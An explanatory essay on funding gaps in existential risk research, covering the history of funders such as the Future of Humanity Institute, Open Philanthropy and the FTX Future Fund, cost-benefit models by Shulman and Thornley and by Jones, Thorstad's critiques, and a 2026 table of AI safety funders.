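# Funding gaps in existential risk research and the case for donating to it

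## What existential risk research is and who has paid for it

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even though billions of people might live under it. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten and left farms, governments and universities working would be a global catastrophe, but almost certainly not an existential one. Many funders use the wider category, so a total for "catastrophic risk" can include work on disasters that most people would survive.

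The philosopher Nick Bostrom was studying existential risks by 2001, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Many who took up the subject after him were longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure how much good an effort does and to get the most good out of it. People who are neither longtermists nor effective altruists still have reason enough to study a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because it would kill everyone now alive.

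In practice, existential risk research looks much like other research. On artificial intelligence (AI), Owain Evans and two research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, a group that Bostrom ran at Oxford, helped create a test of whether AI systems give truthful answers. Ough reports that major developers still use it. On engineered pandemics, the institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2020 proposal by Nelson and Lewis for a British national institute for biological security. They also include a 2022 report by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on how to improve judgments of existential risk, including through better forecasts and better questions. That report belongs to the general study of the future, which looks for ways to compare dangers rather than focusing on one.

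Research on nuclear war often centres on whether the survivors could rebuild. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, gave his working assumptions in a comment on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord took the collapse of civilisation to be roughly ten times as likely as outright extinction, and gave civilisation a 90% chance of recovering from it. On those assumptions, if outright extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance, collapse has a 1 in 100 chance. A tenth of those collapses would be permanent, which adds another 1 in 1,000 and doubles the existential risk. Other commenters disagreed. One argued that a second civilisation would have to manage without the fuels and minerals that the first had used up. Another put the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war some 840,000 times lower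 than the figure they inferred from Ord's comment. Donors comparing nuclear work with AI work have to rely on estimates that are roughly this uncertain.

### What people mean by a funding gap

Someone who says that this research has a funding gap may mean that the world spends less on it than would be best for society. If $2 billion a year were the right amount and the world spent $500 million, the gap would be $1.5 billion. A charity's director usually means an unmet budget: her team needs $1 million for next year and has raised $700,000. A grantmaker tends to mean good applications that the fund rejected for lack of money. The fund had $500,000, fifteen projects deserved $50,000 each, and five of them got nothing. (All of these are made-up numbers.)

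One of these gaps can exist without the others. Every existing organisation could be fully funded while the world spent only a quarter of what it should, because nobody had yet founded the organisations that could use the rest. A charity can also fall short of its budget because its work is poor, and that shortfall is not a reason to donate.

A donor's decision concerns the marginal dollar, the next one given, which can do much more or much less than the average dollar already spent. A laboratory may have spent its first million hiring its two best people, and may spend the next thousand on a slightly better conference trip. One rough clue to the marginal dollar's value is neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder in this field, weighs neglectedness together with importance and tractability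 when it chooses causes, reasoning that money goes further where less has been spent. But some problems attract little money because nobody has found anything useful to do about them.

Funders also have a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they still make a grant. In an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that a global health charity had a good chance of funding if it was about as good as the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity evaluator GiveWell rated that foundation at the time as 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Todd was less precise about the bar for longtermist work. He said funders hoped for projects ten or more times as effective as green energy research, and he pointed to recent grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, as a guide to what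 passed. Funders can lower the bar when they have more money and have to raise it when they have less, so the same proposal can win a grant one year and fail the next.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a gift and what would have happened without it. Suppose someone gives $10,000 to a research group whose main funder would otherwise have provided that money. The group has the same budget it would have had without the gift, and the gift's effect is whatever the main funder does with the $10,000 it saved. When a gift frees another donor's money in this way, it is called displacement, or "funging" among donors.

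### Small institutes and a large foundation

Existential risk research had very little money in the 2000s. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes the early period as short of funds. Sandberg was one of only three salaried researchers besides the director. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff tried to protect time for the questions that interested them more. One member complained at the time that without private donations they had to chase academic grants, that the grants forced them into less relevant work, and that private donors might then hold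 that work against them.

Much larger sums came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 the couple were setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes what followed. The collaboration began as GiveWell Labs, started looking at global catastrophic risks in 2013, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began making grants for AI safety in 2015. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 (in June, according to GiveWell 2017), dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019, and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

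According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Open Philanthropy's giving across all its causes rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then deliberately stopped increasing its giving for several years so that it could evaluate its progress and build up its staff. So by the late 2010s, the field's biggest funder had more money than it was ready to give away.

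Bostrom's institute received some of the new money. Elon Musk became a donor after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published in 2014, and 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* also lists the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute among the institute's funders. By July 2022, the institute had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

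The Future of Humanity Institute closed anyway, on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute wrote that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Former staff told Ough that they thought the university meant to stifle them, while a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute had constantly suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Whoever was at fault, the institute could not take money that donors were willing to give. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, was offered philanthropic funding to extend his COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world in time for a second wave. Getting the university to accept the grant proved too difficult, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. The general term for this limit is absorptive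 capacity, meaning how much money a field can spend well in a given period with the people and organisations it has.

### The overhang of 2021

Todd argued as early as 2015 that money for longtermist work was growing faster than the number of people able to use it, which he called a funding overhang. Between 2017 and 2019 he wondered whether the number of people was catching up. In July 2021 he concluded that the overhang was larger than ever.

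Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours that donors had committed about $46.1 billion to effective altruism. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion, the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded after 2015, for $16.5 billion, and everyone else for about $7 billion. Actual spending was around $420 million a year, or about 1% of the total, based on a figure from early 2020. Todd warned that these numbers were very rough and mostly off the top of his head. They also covered every cause in effective altruism, especially global health, so only part of the money could be expected to go to existential risk.

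He illustrated the overhang with round, partly invented numbers. He assumed that donors need to employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 a year each, and that a fortune can yield 2% a year forever. The overhang is the income left after paying those salaries. The bottom row of this table shows the same calculation for roughly what remained of his $46.1 billion figure without the FTX founders.

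| | Money | People | Salaries per year | Income per year | Overhang per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $75 million | $200 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $225 million | $1,000 million | $775 million |
| 2021, without FTX | $30 billion | 7,500 | $225 million | $600 million | $375 million |

Even without FTX, the calculation gives an overhang three times that of 2015, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It counts a billionaire's wealth as money available to spend now, even though the owner may take decades to give it away. It also subtracts only the salaries of people already in the movement, although Todd himself pointed out that the money could pay outsiders, such as academic researchers. The calculation is a reasonable way to show that wealth was growing faster than membership, but it can't be used to determine whether a good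 project would find a funder.

Todd conceded something close to this within months. In his October talk at a conference in London, which 80,000 Hours later published, he said that speaking of an overhang had confused people because it made money sound easy to get. Plenty of funding was available, he said, but only for projects that met a very high bar. He still thought people were scarcer than money. For some senior roles, he said he would often prefer one well-suited person to millions of dollars a year in extra donations, and he suggested that people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate should seriously consider switching. This was discouraging advice for someone deciding whether to give, and it came from one of the movement's best-known advisers at the time.

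### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, events seemed to support Todd's view. At the end of February, the FTX Future Fund announced its first open round of grants. Most of its parent foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The upper figure was more than twice Todd's estimate of annual spending across all of effective altruism.

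By the middle of June the fund had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Some of this went through regranting, in which the fund gave more than a hundred chosen people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to make grants on their own judgment. Only part of the money went to existential risk, even loosely defined. About $30 million was for biological risk and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million for AI, while $34 million went to effective altruism itself and the rest to things like economic growth. The EA Forum gives a lower total, around $100 million over the fund's whole life, perhaps because the fund promised some grants in instalments and never paid the later ones.

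The five people running the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed. Fortune (2022) reported the resignations the next morning. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business funding them, and that many grants already promised would probably go unpaid. This left grantees who had made plans based on those promises worse off than if they had never been promised money.

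Todd warned in his 2021 post that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, but he still counted the founders' stake at close to full value. That stake was more than a third of the total.

### From shortage to a partial recovery

By early 2024 Todd had reversed his advice. His *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, around the end of February. He reported that donors' funds had shrunk, while the number of things worth funding in AI safety had risen dramatically. Philanthropists were giving perhaps $30 million a year in total to nuclear security, with almost nothing coming from effective altruists. He thought that fundraising, starting new foundations and earning money in order to donate it had all become more valuable than a couple of years earlier.

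Todd also worried about dependence on one funder. With FTX gone, the money was more concentrated than ever in Open Philanthropy, and he found it plausible that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's. A commenter objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. The reply was that a second funder would have different ideas and make careers in the field less precarious, and that if the movement had, say, $20 billion to allocate, a 10% improvement in its decisions would be worth $2 billion. Another commenter answered that a new foundation would fund a good deal that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, which is displacement on the scale of a billion dollars. Todd's side agreed that this would shrink the benefit. "Several times" seems optimistic to me, but there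 is still a case for having more than one large funder.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 2024 verdict. Todd could not name the people he spoke to, and many people who run organisations in this field depend on grants, so they have an interest in concluding that grants are scarce. He also presented no figures showing that spending had fallen. Over the longer run, it clearly rose. Coefficient Giving had directed nearly $1 billion across all causes by late 2019 and over $4 billion by mid-2025, an average of more than $500 million a year in between. Todd described a shortage relative to the opportunities, with good projects multiplying faster than the money for them. The 2021 formula could not have detected that shortage. With inputs of $20 billion and 7,500 people, it still gives an overhang of $175 million a year.

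The supply of money improved in 2025, at least at the largest funder. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November and announced that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and already more than twice that in 2025. The announcement was partly a sales pitch, inviting anyone looking to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch. Its figures covered every cause the organisation supports, and it did not report how much of the new donors' money went to existential risk. The two joint funds it described as the start of this work were $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress.

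## Why too little may be spent, and how much would be enough

Most of the money described so far came from a small number of rich people, which is a strange way to pay for protection against a disaster that would kill everyone. Governments pay for armies and flood defences, and people buy their own smoke alarms. Economists have a standard explanation for why neither governments nor markets would do much to prevent extinction.

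### Who pays for safety and who gets it

Safety from extinction is a public good, meaning that nobody can withhold it from people who don't pay, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A company that made engineered pandemics impossible would protect everyone equally, whether or not they paid, so almost nobody would have a reason to pay. A government can get around this within its own country by taxing everyone. But it can't tax foreigners, and Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that even a large nation would capture only a small part of the value of the safety it produced.

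Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world consisted of twenty equal countries, and a programme to make laboratories safer would cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion, or $5 billion to each country. A country that paid for the programme alone would lose $5 billion, although the world would gain $90 billion. If all twenty split the bill, each would pay $500 million and get $5 billion of safety. But any one country could save its $500 million by staying out. The other nineteen would still find the programme worthwhile at about $526 million each, and the country that stayed out would get the same $5 billion of safety without paying. Since every country has this incentive to stay out, the programme may never start.

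The same thing can happen with more realistic numbers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate, using cautious assumptions, that cutting the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $646 billion to the United States. If the cut cost $1 trillion, it would be worth buying for a coalition of countries but not for the United States alone.

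A world government would do better, but it would still spend too little. Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival may not have been born yet, so they don't vote or pay taxes. Bostrom says they would happily pay us astronomical sums for a little more effort if there were a way to make the trade.

Politicians have their own reasons to neglect the problem. A minister who prevents a pandemic can't point to the disaster she averted, but voters can see what she spent. If a disaster killed everyone, no voters would be left to punish the politicians who failed to prevent it, and no government could learn from the failure, which is how governments usually improve safety. Voters are also unlikely to press for prevention, since most have never thought much about a kind of disaster that has never occurred. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by Open Philanthropy,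 now called Coefficient Giving, argued that philanthropists have a reason to step in because governments and companies may not have enough incentive to deal with unlikely, uncertain disasters whose harm would fall on everyone.

Companies can also increase the danger, because a company that builds a dangerous technology keeps the profits but bears only a small part of the risk. Shulman and Thornley add that the company most likely to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. For example, if nine out of ten laboratories hold back a new AI system because they think the risk is high, the tenth will still release it if it thinks the risk is low.

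All this is a good reason to expect too little spending, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall. Governments do pay for some global public goods. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, although much of it was poorly suited to the most extreme threats. More money also wouldn't automatically improve safety. Bostrom worried that new research money would flow to minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study, and that governments might use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression or for restricting civil liberties.

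### Ord's comparison with ice cream

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt University philosopher and otherwise one of the field's sharpest critics, expresses some sympathy with this complaint. Ord also estimated that the world spent only $10 million to $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020.

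The comparison with ice cream shows that the world could afford to spend more, but not that it should. The world presumably also spends more on ice cream than on preventing shark attacks, and that doesn't mean shark-attack prevention is short of money. A donor needs to know whether existential risk research actually reduces the risk, and comparing totals can't settle that. The totals also depend on what is counted. Counting all of the $3 billion for American biosecurity would make the world look far more careful than counting only the part aimed at the worst pandemics.

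### The argument from the size of the future

To work out what is at stake, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants could live on Earth for another billion years.

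Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Reducing the chance of losing all of them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would therefore save at least 100 million lives in expectation.

10¹⁶ lives × 1/100,000,000 = 100 million lives

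So a change in risk far too small to notice would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The calculation assumes, as Bostrom states, that lives have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject the last part, because they think it is good to make existing people happy but care much less, or not at all, about creating new happy people. They should still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill the eight billion people alive today, but the 10¹⁶ future lives would add little or nothing to their reasons.

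Bostrom's argument is also nearly useless for setting a budget. If reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, almost any sum is worth spending on it. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. A government that followed the argument literally would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for projects such as underground colonies, whose residents would stay inside permanently and train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove that government from office, and Shulman and Thornley think they would have some justification.

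### What people alive today should be willing to pay

Shulman and Thornley therefore start again from the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their probabilities for the next century from Ord: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the coming decade, so a catastrophe would kill more than half of them. The average American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

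Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value these lives using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life. That is the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure. Shulman and Thornley also discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade.

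181,500 lives × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The argument depends almost entirely on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. Under the cautious assumptions, the package is not worthwhile if the true figure is below about 0.06 percentage points.

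The package also includes very little of what donors in this field usually fund. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, roughly $300 billion is for pandemics, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a national network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, and work on nuclear war gets at most the same. The headline result is therefore mostly a case for public health infrastructure.

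A government's test is also easier to pass than a donor's. Cutting the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, which at $400 billion is $80,000 per life. On the more generous assumption of 0.5 points, it is $16,000. Either figure is a bargain for a government that values a life at $7 million, but GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets would save a life from malaria. A donor who cares only about people alive today and can buy only an average slice of this package would save more lives by buying bed nets. To prefer existential risk, she has to find something much more cost-effective than the average or give some weight to future people. Shulman and Thornley expect some parts of the package to be far more cost-effective than the whole. They also think private effort can go into getting governments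 to pay, which might achieve more than buying the wastewater monitors directly.

This approach implies a limit to how much should be spent, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of adding others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen with a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

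They also give some weight to future people, by letting governments count whatever citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term survival. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think would pay for extensive refuges where survivors could wait out a disaster.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, was surprised that standard economics could say anything useful about the subject at all. He was struck by the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But many experts think the chance that AI kills everyone is at least as high as 0.3%, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what the same attitude to danger would imply.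 His basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, which is about 180. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so it could make sense to spend about 1.8% of national income on the problem. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

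That version treats effectiveness as fixed. In the full model each extra dollar does less than the one before, and some of the risk can't be removed at any price. Jones's central case assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about ten years from now, if nobody spends anything to prevent it;
- money can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending one full year's national income would remove half of the removable part.

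The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is around $4.4 trillion a year, using Jones's figure of about $85,000 of income per American. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of national income.

Two credible cost-benefit analyses differ by a factor of a hundred, which is a reason to be careful about quoting either. Part of the difference is in their aims, since Shulman and Thornley price a particular list of measures, while Jones looks for the point at which spending should stop. But Jones's answer also depends heavily on his inputs. The best share falls from 15.8% to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if he counts one future generation the size of the present one.

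Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of national income. In 65.1% of the runs the best share was at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was zero. Zero comes up more easily than one might expect. Spending nothing is best when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

where effectiveness is now the fraction of removable risk that a year's income would eliminate. In the central case, people would give up 0.6 years' income to be rid of the removable risk, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the chance that AI kills everyone were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. Someone could therefore believe that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody within ten years, accept everything else in Jones's central case, and correctly conclude that the country should spend nothing to prevent it.

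The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has ever spent even a hundredth of a year's national income on AI safety, so Jones has no data on what that would achieve. He handles this honestly by trying almost every value between 0 and 1, but this means the 33.1% is the share of the cases he tried in which zero is the right answer, not the probability that it is. The model also has no limit on how fast a field can find competent people, which matters a lot at $4.4 trillion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His result is better evidence that the right number isn't tiny than that it is 8% or 16%.

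### If the danger never passes

Bostrom multiplied a small cut in risk by everyone who could live in the next billion years. This works only if humanity survives both the present danger and the ten million centuries after it. Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the people most alarmed about extinction are the least justified in assuming this. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would almost certainly not survive for ten million centuries.

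Thorstad starts with a simple model from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The table shows the effect of halving the risk in the present century only.

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
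| 2% | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 499.5v | 0.5v |

Halving this century's risk is always worth 0.5v, or half a century's worth of human life. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, because the next century is just as dangerous. If donors can lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of halving it, a higher starting risk weakens the case for donating. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

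Bostrom's example gives a much smaller value on these terms. With a billion people alive at a time, one century holds about a billion lives. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect five centuries, or 5 billion lives, if it is certain to survive this one. Reducing this century's risk by one chance in 100 million is then worth 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Thorstad tries several ways to recover the large numbers. One is to let each century be more valuable than the last, since the future may hold more people living better lives. If value grows linearly and the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5v. Without growth, even removing a tenth of the risk in every future century at once is worth only about 0.56v. Assuming a lower risk makes a much bigger difference.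 At 0.2% per century with the faster growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 50,000v. So the argument from the size of the future is strongest for people who think humanity is fairly safe.

Thorstad's companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), finds similar problems in published estimates. He observes that for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, but longtermists commonly put it at 15% to 20%. He also doubts that Bostrom's assumption of a billion people is conservative, since standard population models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below that.

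Thorstad's most detailed example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked what it would cost to save a year of human life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%, and that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. They estimated the risk in three ways, one for each row below. Thorstad redid the calculation assuming a 20% chance of extinction from all causes in every century, and then again assuming also that the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century.

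| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, and an effect on this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

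Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Most of the original estimates are better than that, but none of those in the last column are.

This is a strong objection to Bostrom but a much weaker one to Shulman and Thornley or to Jones, whose arguments hardly rely on the distant future. In Thorstad's model, halving a 20% risk of extinction this century would be worth 0.5v, or half a century of all human life, which is an enormous amount of good by any normal standard. It would also save about 800 million of the people alive today, on average. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to present people, and that existential risk reduction could be quite valuable at current levels of spending. But he denies that it is so valuable that other causes hardly matter.

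### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. If humanity gets through it, the risk falls to a low level and stays there. Bostrom similarly compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be fairly safe on the launch pad or in space but can't stay where it is.

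The table shows Thorstad's calculations of how this would change the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

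The reply succeeds if and only if the dangerous period is short and the later period is very safe. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead afterwards, should do nearly anything to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die, and might as well enjoy the time left.

In a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Carl Shulman gave several reasons to expect the danger to pass. New technologies may bring fewer surprises as humanity approaches the limits of what is possible. Violence has declined over history. Better surveillance or lie detection could make it harder for a small group to cause a disaster, and people who had settled far apart in space would be hard to kill all at once. He expected Earth-derived civilisation to exist in a million years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at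 the FTX Future Fund, built an economic model in which, as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more and more on safety until the risk falls towards zero.

Thorstad finds these reasons too weak. Settling space would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000. A hostile AI or a determined terrorist could probably reach Mars. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the danger, while most people in this field blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety.

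The assumption that the danger will soon pass is awkward for fundraisers who also use the public goods argument. On that argument, governments neglect existential risk because nations free-ride and future people can't vote, which are permanent features of politics. If that's right, governments will probably go on neglecting the risk, and the danger may not pass soon. A donor who relies on both arguments needs some reason to think the future will be better governed than the present. Advanced AI might provide one by putting the world under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. It may be the most important one for donors who work on AI, so leaving it out is a large gap in his case against the time of perils.

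A donor doesn't have to be certain that the reply is right, either. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, where the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, and a 90% chance to Thorstad's simple model, where the risk never falls. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16v on average, which is 160 times its value under the simple model alone, and almost all of that comes from the case she thinks unlikely.

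### Small chances of enormous gains

Acting on a 10% chance of a vast gain may be reasonable. But the same reasoning would justify acting on a chance of one in a million, or one in a trillion, as long as the imagined future is large enough. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of a vast gain decide everything.

In his paper, for example, Bostrom estimates that there could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if future minds run on computers. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct and calculates that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, so the printed figure is too small by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. An argument that reaches the same conclusion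 despite an error that large depends little on evidence, and a donor who accepted it would have to give her money to whoever described the largest future.

A good rule that avoids this is hard to find. Ignoring every probability below some threshold, say one in a billion, can go wrong when many people act together. Suppose Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and 400 million people could pay for it with $1,000 each. Each person's share of the reduction would be about 2.5 in a trillion, so everyone who followed the rule would refuse, and a package that might save 5 million lives on average would go unfunded. A single government using the same rule would fund the whole package. The threshold makes more sense when it applies to what everyone's money achieves together. The package is then well above the threshold, while Bostrom's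 billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is still below it.

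## How large the gap is in 2026

Nobody keeps official accounts of global spending on existential risk research. The best public count, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), covers only AI safety. Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors fund them in public, published it in the summer and has updated it since. Manifund also raises money for AI safety, so it isn't neutral, but the bulletin's footnotes explain where most of the figures come from.

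The table's figures are in millions of dollars. The 2025 column and the last column come from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The totals are simple sums of the rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026, as of summer | Expected for 2026, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
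| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Smaller funders | 32 | about 40 | 93 |
| Total | 566 | about 1,790 | 1,852 |

Longview advises rich donors and mostly directs their money. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, announced in July, lets several funders share one set of evaluators.

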